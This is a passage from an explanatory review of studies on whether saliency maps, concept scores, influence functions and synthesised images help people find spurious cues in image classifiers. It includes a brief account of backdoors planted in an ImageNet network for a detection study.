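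These gains are rough because one person's rating can move a median by a full point. If 13 of 25 people choose 4 and the other 12 choose 3, the median is 4, but it falls to 3 if one person switches from 4 to 3. The medians can also be erratic. The warned control group rated the cue-reliant model higher than the normal one, although a warning should hardly make people prefer the faulty model. This result accounts for one point of every gain in the warned group. The table therefore doesn't prove that SmoothGrad is useful, but it is poor support for the claim that SmoothGrad is useless.

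The ratings from warned SmoothGrad users are still disappointing for anyone who recommends maps. These users knew that the model might rely on a false cue, and in computed tests on dog breeds, the maps of cue-reliant models resembled the mask of the tag quite well. Their median rating was nevertheless 3, possibly because the normal models' maps resembled that mask about equally well. TCAV can spare its users the interpretation, because it gives the cue its own score if someone includes it among the concepts.

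### A map that gives away the answer

Maps might not help people because the maps are poor, or because people can't do much even with good ones. To tell these explanations apart, Im and colleagues included an "oracle", an artificial map that they drew by simple rules to reveal the right answer.

The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. One classifier detected buses and trains. The other, with the mislabelled class, had learned to call cars, vans and trucks "bus or train". Participants studied 32 examples with both classifiers' answers. They then said which classifier was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images, and which one they would deploy at a station in three situations. The oracle highlighted a vehicle if the classifier's answer was "bus or train", and some other object if it wasn't.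 When the two classifiers agreed, the more confident one's map was brighter.

Some groups saw maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them while answering the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Maps | With the examples only | With the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 |
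| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 |

After correction for the number of comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps, not even the oracle group. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer. They were right 57 per cent of the time without maps and between 54 and 68 per cent with them, but these differences were not significant either.

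The experiment was too small to show that even a perfect map is useless. Its 42 participants were split into seven groups of about six. The published confidence intervals are what one gets by treating each person's 15 answers as independent, although someone who misunderstands the classifiers will get many questions wrong for the same reason. Even on this generous assumption, a difference had to be about 18 percentage points to count as significant. The oracle's 8-point advantage could be luck or a real benefit that the experiment was unable to confirm. SmoothGrad's scores were 12 points above the group without maps in one setting and 19 below it in the other, which suggests how much luck may be involved. Im and colleagues name the small sample as a major limitation.

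In their written descriptions, five of the 12 participants with the oracle mentioned that one of the classifiers reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. So the oracle may have helped people understand the fault, even though it did not clearly improve their choices.

In the blurring task, real maps may have hindered people. If the classifier detected no bus or train in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps noticed this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. If maps made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about once in 500 experiments, but this is one of several comparisons that Im and colleagues could have highlighted. People who had maps for every question mostly described how they read each map,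 which Im and colleagues think may have kept them from noticing patterns across images. One participant with Grad-CAM concluded that the classifier looked for streaks of similar colour.

### Weak biases in artificial animals

Snow and canyons are easy to see once someone thinks of them, and the networks relied on them heavily. Real biases can be weaker and can overlap with the object itself, as when a network judges a face partly by skin colour. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues planted biases of this kind in computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of eight blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. The animals differ in whether one pair of legs is shifted towards the middle of the body or away from it. In borderline cases, a Peeky was more likely to be blue and a Stretchy red. Peekies also tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies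 round ones. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept the answers of the 192 who passed a check that they understood the task. Each person said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Guessing would have been right half the time. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by how certain the network was, with no explanation. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures that the researchers had altered step by step to change the network's answer. A third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

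| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not significant. Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, but they also altered the background very slightly. Of the 21 people who noticed the change, 12 decided that the background mattered.

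People who saw the concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. When the highlighting covered the whole animal, they couldn't tell whether this was because of its colour, its shape or the position of its legs. Attribution maps have the same limitation, so people may also do badly with them, but Sixt and colleagues did not test any.

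Sixt and colleagues designed the sorted pictures as a baseline that any explanation should beat. It is more demanding than the few unsorted predictions that people see in most studies, and it takes almost no effort to produce. But the answer key is less clear-cut than the percentages suggest. Changing the shape of the blocks reversed the network's answer in 3.9 per cent of cases, and changing the background did so in 2.6 per cent, so a participant could reasonably have concluded that shape hardly mattered. Sixt and colleagues count shape as relevant because changing it moved the score in a consistent direction, while changing the background moved it either way.

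In the pilot studies, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Both dog studies measured success by asking whether people would recommend the model. A high rating there doesn't prove that someone overlooked the cue, because they may have seen it and not minded.

### Recent studies and common limits

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly ask related questions. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) used maps and planted faults in *Do Explanations Expose Bias?*. They trained a fair face-recognition network on balanced artificial faces and two biased networks on data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people then compared LRP maps from these networks in 32 trials. Because they had a fair network for comparison, which an inspector normally lacks, even a clear success would not mean that people can spot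 the bias from one network's maps.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), users look for false cues in models built to be interpretable, but the instructions first tell them about the wolves and the snow, so they are like the warned participants of 2022. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students rated how much gradient maps made them trust a classification. The maps came from networks trained in three ways, none with a planted fault. Such ratings can show which maps people like, but not whether people would stop trusting a network that didn't deserve it.

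*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a systematic review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, covered a much wider range of tasks and found that the maps can improve people's performance but often have no effect or make it worse. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI than when it was about the image. This is mildly encouraging for fault-finding, which is a task about the AI.

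The studies with planted faults are limited as evidence about hospitals. Most used familiar objects and showed the predictions, so participants could often judge the classifier by checking its answers. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about. Maps could then be more valuable, because a layperson who can't read an X-ray can still see that a map highlights a tag, or less valuable, because that person can't tell whether a highlighted patch of bone makes medical sense.

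Specialists don't necessarily gain from maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, a further gain that was not significant. But the experiment tested whether maps improve diagnoses, and maps that don't could still reveal a faulty model.

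An experiment can separate people's opinion of the predictions from their opinion of the explanations. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants first see only the image and the AI's decision, and say whether the decision is correct. They then see the explanation, in the form of concept images, and rate the AI's performance. The dog studies collected a single overall rating, so the researchers had to infer what it was based on from people's stated reasons.

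Participants also saw few images, all chosen by the researchers. This matters most when the cue is unknown, because someone who looks at a few random X-rays may never see one with the tag. Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed showing a small set of examples whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. They tested this on the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, with 100 people for each combination of explanation and selection method. People chose between the original classifier and one trained after many misleading words had been removed. They picked the better classifier considerably more often with the selected examples than with random ones. The method needs features that recur across examples, as words do but patches of pixels don't. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to make the selection for images.

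## Why a map can misreport what a network uses

A careful reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from an attribution map, because the map may lack the information they need or highlight pixels that had no part in the decision. Some of these failures are specific to one family of methods, such as those using the $z^+$ rule, whose maps lose information about the later layers. Others affect almost any method that gives each pixel a single score.

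### Where, but not what

The experiment with two kinds of fox suggested that a map can show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. For example, consider two tiny networks that each look at two neighbouring background pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$. The first computes the class score as $a + b$, so it responds to a bright background. The second computes it as $a - b$, so it responds to a sharp edge between the pixels, which a blur would remove. The derivatives are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Gradient maps show absolute values, so the two networks get the same map. A map that kept the signs would differ between the two networks, but in a photograph the viewer would have to recognise a blur from plus and minus signs scattered over thousands of pixels.

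Even if the maps in the 2022 study had highlighted the blurred backgrounds perfectly, an inspector could not have known whether the network relied on the blur or on something else in the background, such as grass. Adebayo and colleagues would still have counted such a map as a full success, because their masks mark only where a cue is. Cues that overlap with the object are even harder to identify from a map. One cue that Zhou and colleagues planted was a darkened image centre, where the bird is likely to be. A map that highlights the centre would look reasonable to someone who expects the network to use the bird.

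### Two cues where one would do

A different problem arises when a network has two cues but needs only one. Let $a = 1$ if an X-ray has a hospital tag and $b = 1$ if it has a second mark from the same hospital, and let the network compute

$$f(a, b) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

The output is 0 when neither mark is present and 1 when either or both are. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the DeepLIFT paper, contains an example of this kind. When both marks are present, the output is on a flat stretch, as in the one-input example of Sundararajan and colleagues, so the gradient is zero with respect to both marks.

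Integrated Gradients starts from an image with neither mark and fades both in. The output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - 2\alpha)$, which rises until the halfway point and then stays flat:

$$\text{IG}_a = \int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The second mark also gets 0.5. SHAP also gives each mark 0.5, because it averages over both orders of adding the marks, and whichever is added first contributes 1 while the other contributes 0. Yet removing either mark alone leaves the output unchanged, since $f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1$.

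Each result is correct for the quantity its method computes, but all of them can mislead an inspector. The gradient map makes the network appear to ignore both marks. Integrated Gradients shows both, but an engineer who checks by erasing the tag will see no change and may conclude that the map was wrong. The usual pixel-deletion test has the same problem because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it treats whichever of the two features it deletes first as useless.

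One remedy is to treat the two marks as a unit. The pair then gets a credit of 1, which matches the drop in output from 1 to 0 when both marks are removed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this with two theoretical results: ordinary attributions fail on some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. Finding the right groups is difficult, and *Sum-of-Parts* uses a network that learns them during training.

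Redundancy also makes maps differ between networks. Of two equally accurate networks, one may rely more on the tag and the other more on the second mark, so a faithful ranking of the marks has to differ between the networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, so that they carry much the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each network, stable across networks and complete, meaning free of ties. The proof checker Lean has verified the core proof. Someone inspecting a single network can give up stability and ask only for faithfulness, but the result is a problem for scores such as CCM, which compare the maps of separately trained networks.

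### When gradients rank pixels wrongly

Gradient maps rest on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by ranking the pixels of every image in a dataset by their gradients. They then made two new datasets, one with only the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels and one with only the bottom $k$ per cent, and trained a new network on each. Their score is the difference in accuracy:

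$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when $k$ was below about 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more useful ones. But a simpler network trained on photographs of house numbers had positive scores, and one trained on Fashion-MNIST scored about the same as a random ranking.

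Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, raised scores substantially. At $k = 20$, three other convolutional architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, but roughly 15 after adversarial training.

The test measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, which may not use the same pixels as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also built images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers.

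The gradient maps of normally trained networks still highlighted both blocks, as did the maps from Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and Occlusion. When the digit was always in the top block, the maps mostly highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the map of one image shows places where the evidence appears in other images. Adversarial training largely removed this leakage.

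A small example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, all the others are 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero number. A network with the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ is always right, but its gradient is 1 for all five numbers, whichever one holds the evidence. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a solution whose gradient is also equally large wherever the evidence could appear, and zero elsewhere.

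Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is for. The gradient correctly shows that a change in any of the five numbers would move the score. Zhou and colleagues would accept such a map, since they allow credit anywhere in the rectangle where their watermark can appear. But it would mislead a user who wants to know which part of this image decided the answer. Some of the apparent leakage may also be accurate. Occlusion maps record actual changes in the score, so they suggest that the score did respond to the pattern of lines, even though the answer rarely did.

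### What the gradient may describe instead

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a class score can change without any effect on the network's decisions. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, but it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of $g$. Suppose a two-class network has the scores $3a$ and $a$, so only pixel $a$ affects its predictions. Adding $100b$ to both scores, where $b$ is another pixel, leaves every prediction unchanged, but the gradient map now marks $b$ as far more important than $a$.

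This trick doesn't affect the gradient of the loss, because that gradient depends on the probabilities. But using loss gradients doesn't solve the problem in general, since Shah and colleagues also found negative DiffROAR scores with them.

Nobody adds such a function on purpose, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks often do show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier also contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. If all classes are equally common, one can read the scores as

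$$p(x \mid c) \propto e^{S_c(x)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

On this reading, the gradient shows how to make the image more typical of its class rather than what separates that class from the others. Maps for "cat" and "dog" might both highlight the eyes, although having eyes doesn't help to tell a cat from a dog.

To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to bring the implicit model closer to the real images. The gradients became more structured and explained more, while moving the implicit model away from the images had the opposite effect. The closer match lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. The experiment shows that the implicit model affects the maps, but it is still a conjecture that the implicit model explains the maps of ordinary networks.

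### Pixels that cancel out noise

A network can also make good use of a pixel that reveals nothing about the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses this using an example from Haufe and colleagues (2014). In terms of X-rays, let $z$ be 1 if the patient is ill and −1 if not, and let $\eta$ be the exposure, which varies at random from image to image. A pixel on the lesion records $x_1 = z + \eta$, while a pixel in the empty corner records only the exposure, $x_2 = \eta$.

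| Label $z$ | Exposure $\eta$ | Lesion pixel $x_1$ | Corner pixel $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

If all four cases are equally common, the corner pixel alone predicts no better than chance, but a model that subtracts it from the lesion pixel is always right. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature.

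The weights of this model are 1 and −1, so a gradient map gives both pixels the same importance. For the first row, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives credits of 4 and −3, so the corner receives 43 per cent of the total absolute score. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model, but its conclusion holds.) LIME and the usual versions of SHAP also give the corner credit. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor can get more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

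A few methods, including PatternNet and PatternAttribution in this linear setting, assign no importance to the corner. Besides the model, they use statistics of the training data, such as the covariance between a feature and the model's output. In the table, this covariance is 1 for the lesion pixel and 0 for the corner.

Wilming and colleagues count credit for the corner as a mistake, because they define an important feature as one with a statistical association with the label. But the model does use the corner, and it would fail if another hospital printed something there. For someone who wants to know what a network relies on, the map is therefore right to highlight the corner, and PatternAttribution is wrong to give it zero. People may still misinterpret the map by taking a highlighted corner for a false cue when the network is using it to correct the exposure, since the map doesn't distinguish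 between the two.

Clark and colleagues considered whether suppression explained why their maps assigned importance to uninformative watermarks, but concluded that the main cause was how conspicuous the watermarks were.

### Good maps and good generalisation

Doctors and engineers often take a map that highlights the right anatomy as a sign that a network will work on new patients. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this on two chest X-ray tasks. In the first, detecting an enlarged heart, 90 per cent of the ill patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections. In the second, detecting pneumonia, 90 per cent of the ill patients had X-rays taken from the same direction (front or back). The test images reversed the correlation, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

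They trained some networks normally and others with methods that discourage them from using anything outside a mask of the relevant region. GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the full image and to a copy scrambled outside the mask. A third method trains on scrambled copies. The table gives the AUC on the test images and the overlap between the gradient map and the mask, where 1 is perfect.

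| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Normal, no false correlation in the data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap of the methods in the table, but its networks did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt that saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure.

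The comparison between the first and last rows is more favourable to maps. Both rows describe normally trained networks, but only the first had a false correlation to learn. The overlap was higher without the correlation in both tasks, and the same was true for Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. This comparison is the closest to a test with a planted cue, because the other methods deliberately interfere with what the network learns. GradMask optimises the map itself, so a network can satisfy its penalty without giving up the false cue.

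The false cues here may also have had no clear location, since two hospitals' X-rays can differ in contrast everywhere, including inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues also made artificial images in which the false cue was a small box in a corner. In those images, the overlap and the AUC did rise together. They warn that the X-ray experiments used small samples and extreme correlations. Still, the results are good evidence that a map can match a doctor's outline even when the network will fail elsewhere.

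### A limit on Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

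The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when a feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. The table describes four networks, each with a single input, a baseline of 0 and a present value of 1. Their outputs follow straight lines between the points in the table and continue at the same slope beyond 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Credit | Slope around 1 |
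|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Completeness fixes the credit at $f(1) - f(0)$. A and B therefore get the same credit, although a small change affects only B. D gets no credit even though it responds to small changes. Suppose a user who sees a credit of 1 says "it responds" with probability $h$. The user is then right about B with probability $h$ and about A with probability $1 - h$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $h$, as they would for someone who ignored the credit and tossed a coin.

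Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for networks with any number of features. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the networks that behave in one way when the feature changes by up to $\delta$, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that behave in another. If $h(\phi)$ is the probability that a user who sees the credits $\phi$ decides in favour of the second, then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(\phi_f)\big] + \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi_f) \le 1$$

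"No better than guessing" thus refers to the worst case and does not mean that a user will be wrong about half of all real networks.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of the change. This is hard to dispute, because an all-black image is far from most photographs. Second, the set of possible networks must include those that behave as specified near the image and continue in a few straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can do this, but a defender can reply that training on real photographs may never produce networks like A and D. The defender would then have to explain what training rules out and why that makes the credits reliable.

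Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether training helps, using ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images they also did about as well as guessing.

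For images, however, each question in the experiment was about a single pixel. A watermark covers hundreds of pixels, and in tests with planted cues, SHAP gave the watermark's region clearly more credit than expected by chance. The experiment therefore shows that one pixel's credit is a poor guide to what would happen if that pixel changed, but it doesn't show that SHAP fails to locate watermarks.

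Later theory extends the limit to other methods. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. The same reply applies here, since users may know more about their model than that. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods with the same axioms tend to give similar attributions, so switching between them helps little.

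### Questions that a method can answer

These results don't rule out methods for answering narrower questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient perfectly separates networks that respond to a feature from those that hardly respond. It fails when people use it to answer a different question, such as what would happen if the whole tag disappeared.

People already use SHAP to decide which features to drop, removing those whose average absolute credit is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) defines this as safe when, roughly, the feature does not influence the output on the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every local additive method depends on choices such as the baseline or the way of removing features, and that people should report those choices along with the map. Reporting them would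 not make a map correct, but it would help the reader understand what the map measures.

Often it is simpler to ask the network directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output stays at zero while a feature varies over a range of width $\delta$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit. If it reaches $\varepsilon$ anywhere, it must be above zero over a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ wide. The chance that $n$ random tries all miss this stretch is at most

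$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, eleven tries are enough to find the effect more than 90 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form, up to a factor of two. They estimate that ten watermark pixels that can all vary would need about 20,000 tries, and this number grows exponentially as pixels are added.

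A tester who suspects that a network uses a hospital tag can find out by computing the spurious score on a couple of hundred X-rays, without a map or a search through all those combinations. This doesn't work for a cue that nobody suspects, and an image can be changed in too many ways to try them all.

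## Concept scores, influential examples and pooled maps on the same faults

An attribution map gives one score per pixel for one image, so it can't name a blur or summarise what a network does across a dataset. Other post hoc methods produce different kinds of explanation, such as a score for a named concept, a list of training images, an artificial picture or a summary of many maps. If these reveal the faults that single maps miss, the problem lies with the maps; otherwise, it may lie with post hoc explanation in general.

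### Scores for named concepts

TCAV, the method behind the concept scores in the 2022 user study, is short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user chooses a concept, such as a hospital tag, and collects images that show it and others that don't. A layer inside the network turns each image $x$ into a list of activations $h(x)$, and a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two groups. Its weights form the concept vector $v$, which points from images without the concept towards images with it. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is then

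$$s(x) = \nabla_h S_c\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $s(x)$ is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $s(x)$ is positive. If moving the activations in the direction of the tag raises the "pre-puberty" score for 180 of 200 pre-puberty X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.9.

This format should suit the blur, because the user can supply blurred pictures as examples instead of deciphering a pattern of pixels. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested it on their cue-reliant and normal networks. For the hand X-rays, they chose six clinical concepts that radiologists use to judge bone age: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. A radiologist annotated 325 images for each concept, and the team trained each linear classifier 100 times to guard against concept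 vectors that arise by chance. They compared the networks' scores with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

When the cue was among the tested concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When only the clinical concepts were tested, the scores of cue-reliant and normal networks did not differ significantly for any cue. A user who tests only clinical concepts, such as knuckles and wrists, therefore gets no sign that a network relies on the tag.

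The second result is weaker than it sounds, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If the test compared one score per concept, six on each side, it could have reached significance only if the two sets barely overlapped. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV raises fewer false alarms than maps do, but their table shows no significant difference between the two types of network on images with the cue. By their own definition of the false alarm measure, that similarity should count against TCAV. Still, TCAV did help the warned participants in their user study reject the cue-reliant model.

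Automatic concept extraction (ACE) is meant to find concepts without the user having to name them. It cuts images into segments, groups segments that look alike, and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues tested only the segmentation step. It put the tag in its own segment in 25 per cent of images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur, so they doubt that ACE would find hidden cues.

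For the tag, however, 25 per cent might be enough. A hundred tagged X-rays would yield about 25 nearly identical segments, which could easily form a group of their own. The study did not test whether they do, or whether the group would get a high score. A person would still have to look through the groups and recognise the tag as something that doesn't belong.

### Influential training images

Influence functions can rank training images by how much each one affected a particular prediction. If training image $z_i$ gets slightly more weight, the loss on test image $z_t$ changes at the rate

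$$I(z_t, z_i) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

with the same symbols as in the formula for self-influence, which uses one image in both places. If the most influential training images for an X-ray all carry a hospital tag, the user may begin to suspect the tag.

Such a list doesn't prove the network relies on the cue, though. Every bird in the birds-and-dogs data had the sky behind it. The most influential images for a bird are probably other birds, so they would all show the sky even if the network ignored it.

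In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues compared the lists of influential training images for cue-reliant and normal networks. Influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate, so they trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed the influences for that model instead. Its outputs correlated with the original network's at 0.87. For test images with a cue, a larger share of the top-ranked training images carried the cue in cue-reliant networks than in normal ones. This held for every cue, including the blur, which both the maps and TCAV had missed.

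A common check on such rankings is whether the influential images belong to the same class as the test image. This check made the faulty network look better than the sound one. Only one class carried the cue, so relying on the cue raised the share of influential images from the same class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that the check can create false confidence. For test images without the cue, they found no significant difference between the networks.

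They conclude that the user has to know the cue to pick the right test image. This seems too strict, because anyone who uses influence functions has access to the training images. The tag was on all the pre-puberty X-rays in the training set, so a user who opened a few of them would see it, whichever test image they had started from. The user would still have to find out whether the network relies on the tag, but could do so with the spurious score.

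### Pictures made to reveal the cue

Feature synthesis tools don't need any image that contains the cue. They generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen class, in the hope that a person will recognise the cue in them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared such tools with attribution maps. They planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

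- four patches, such as a smiley that makes the network answer "bullfrog";
- four styles, such as a wood-grain look that turns a ladle into a capuchin monkey;
- four natural objects, such as a fork anywhere in the picture, which makes the network answer "cicada".

The patches and styles produced the planned answer in 82 to 100 per cent of test images, but the natural objects did so in only 31 to 43 per cent. The 2022 study counts a network as cue-reliant only if its spurious score is above 0.85, and this network did not meet that standard for the natural objects.

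Casper and colleagues tested the maps on the easier task. They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images that contained a patch, and computed the correlation between each map and a mask of the patch. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only Occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better on average, and the remaining ten did not. Occlusion was also among the best methods in He and colleagues' trend tests and Colin and colleagues' husky experiment.

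The correlation can underrate methods that give both positive and negative scores, though. Suppose all of a map's credit falls on the patch, split equally between positive and negative scores. The average score is then zero both inside and outside the patch, so the correlation with the mask is also zero. The same map would get a perfect attribution share, because that measure uses absolute scores. This could explain why the plain gradient, usually shown as absolute values, was the only gradient-based method to beat the edge detector on average.

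To test the synthesis tools, Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people. Each person saw pictures from one tool, or from all nine together, and for each backdoor chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With any single tool, people chose correctly no more than 50 per cent of the time overall. All nine tools together gave the best result, but not by a significant margin, and no tool revealed the styles well.

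One of the more successful tools adjusts an image generator until its patches fool the network wherever they appear. Another, SNAFUE, then searches about 265,000 pieces of natural images for ones that affect the network similarly. SNAFUE also exposed flaws that nobody had planted. In another ImageNet network, for example, it found that adding a picture of a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a "carton".

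Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than maps while using less information. But they graded the maps by correlation and the synthesis tools by people's answers, so the results are not on a common scale. The survey also helped people a lot, because the tools already targeted the affected class and the right trigger was always among the options. An inspector would have to go through all 1,000 classes and recognise the trigger without a list. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn backdoors especially strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

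### Planted words

Text avoids one difficulty of images, because a highlighted word, unlike a pixel, has a meaning of its own. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds of cue in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. The cues were a made-up word that determines the label, a word that does so only if a second word is also present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. On each dataset they trained an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and BERT, which is a transformer.

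The behavioural check was strict. On texts whose label depended only on the cue, networks trained with the cue were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, and networks trained without it were right half the time, as expected from guessing. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the cue. They looked only at the top word for one-word cues and at the top two for the others. These are the results for the shorter film reviews:

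| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
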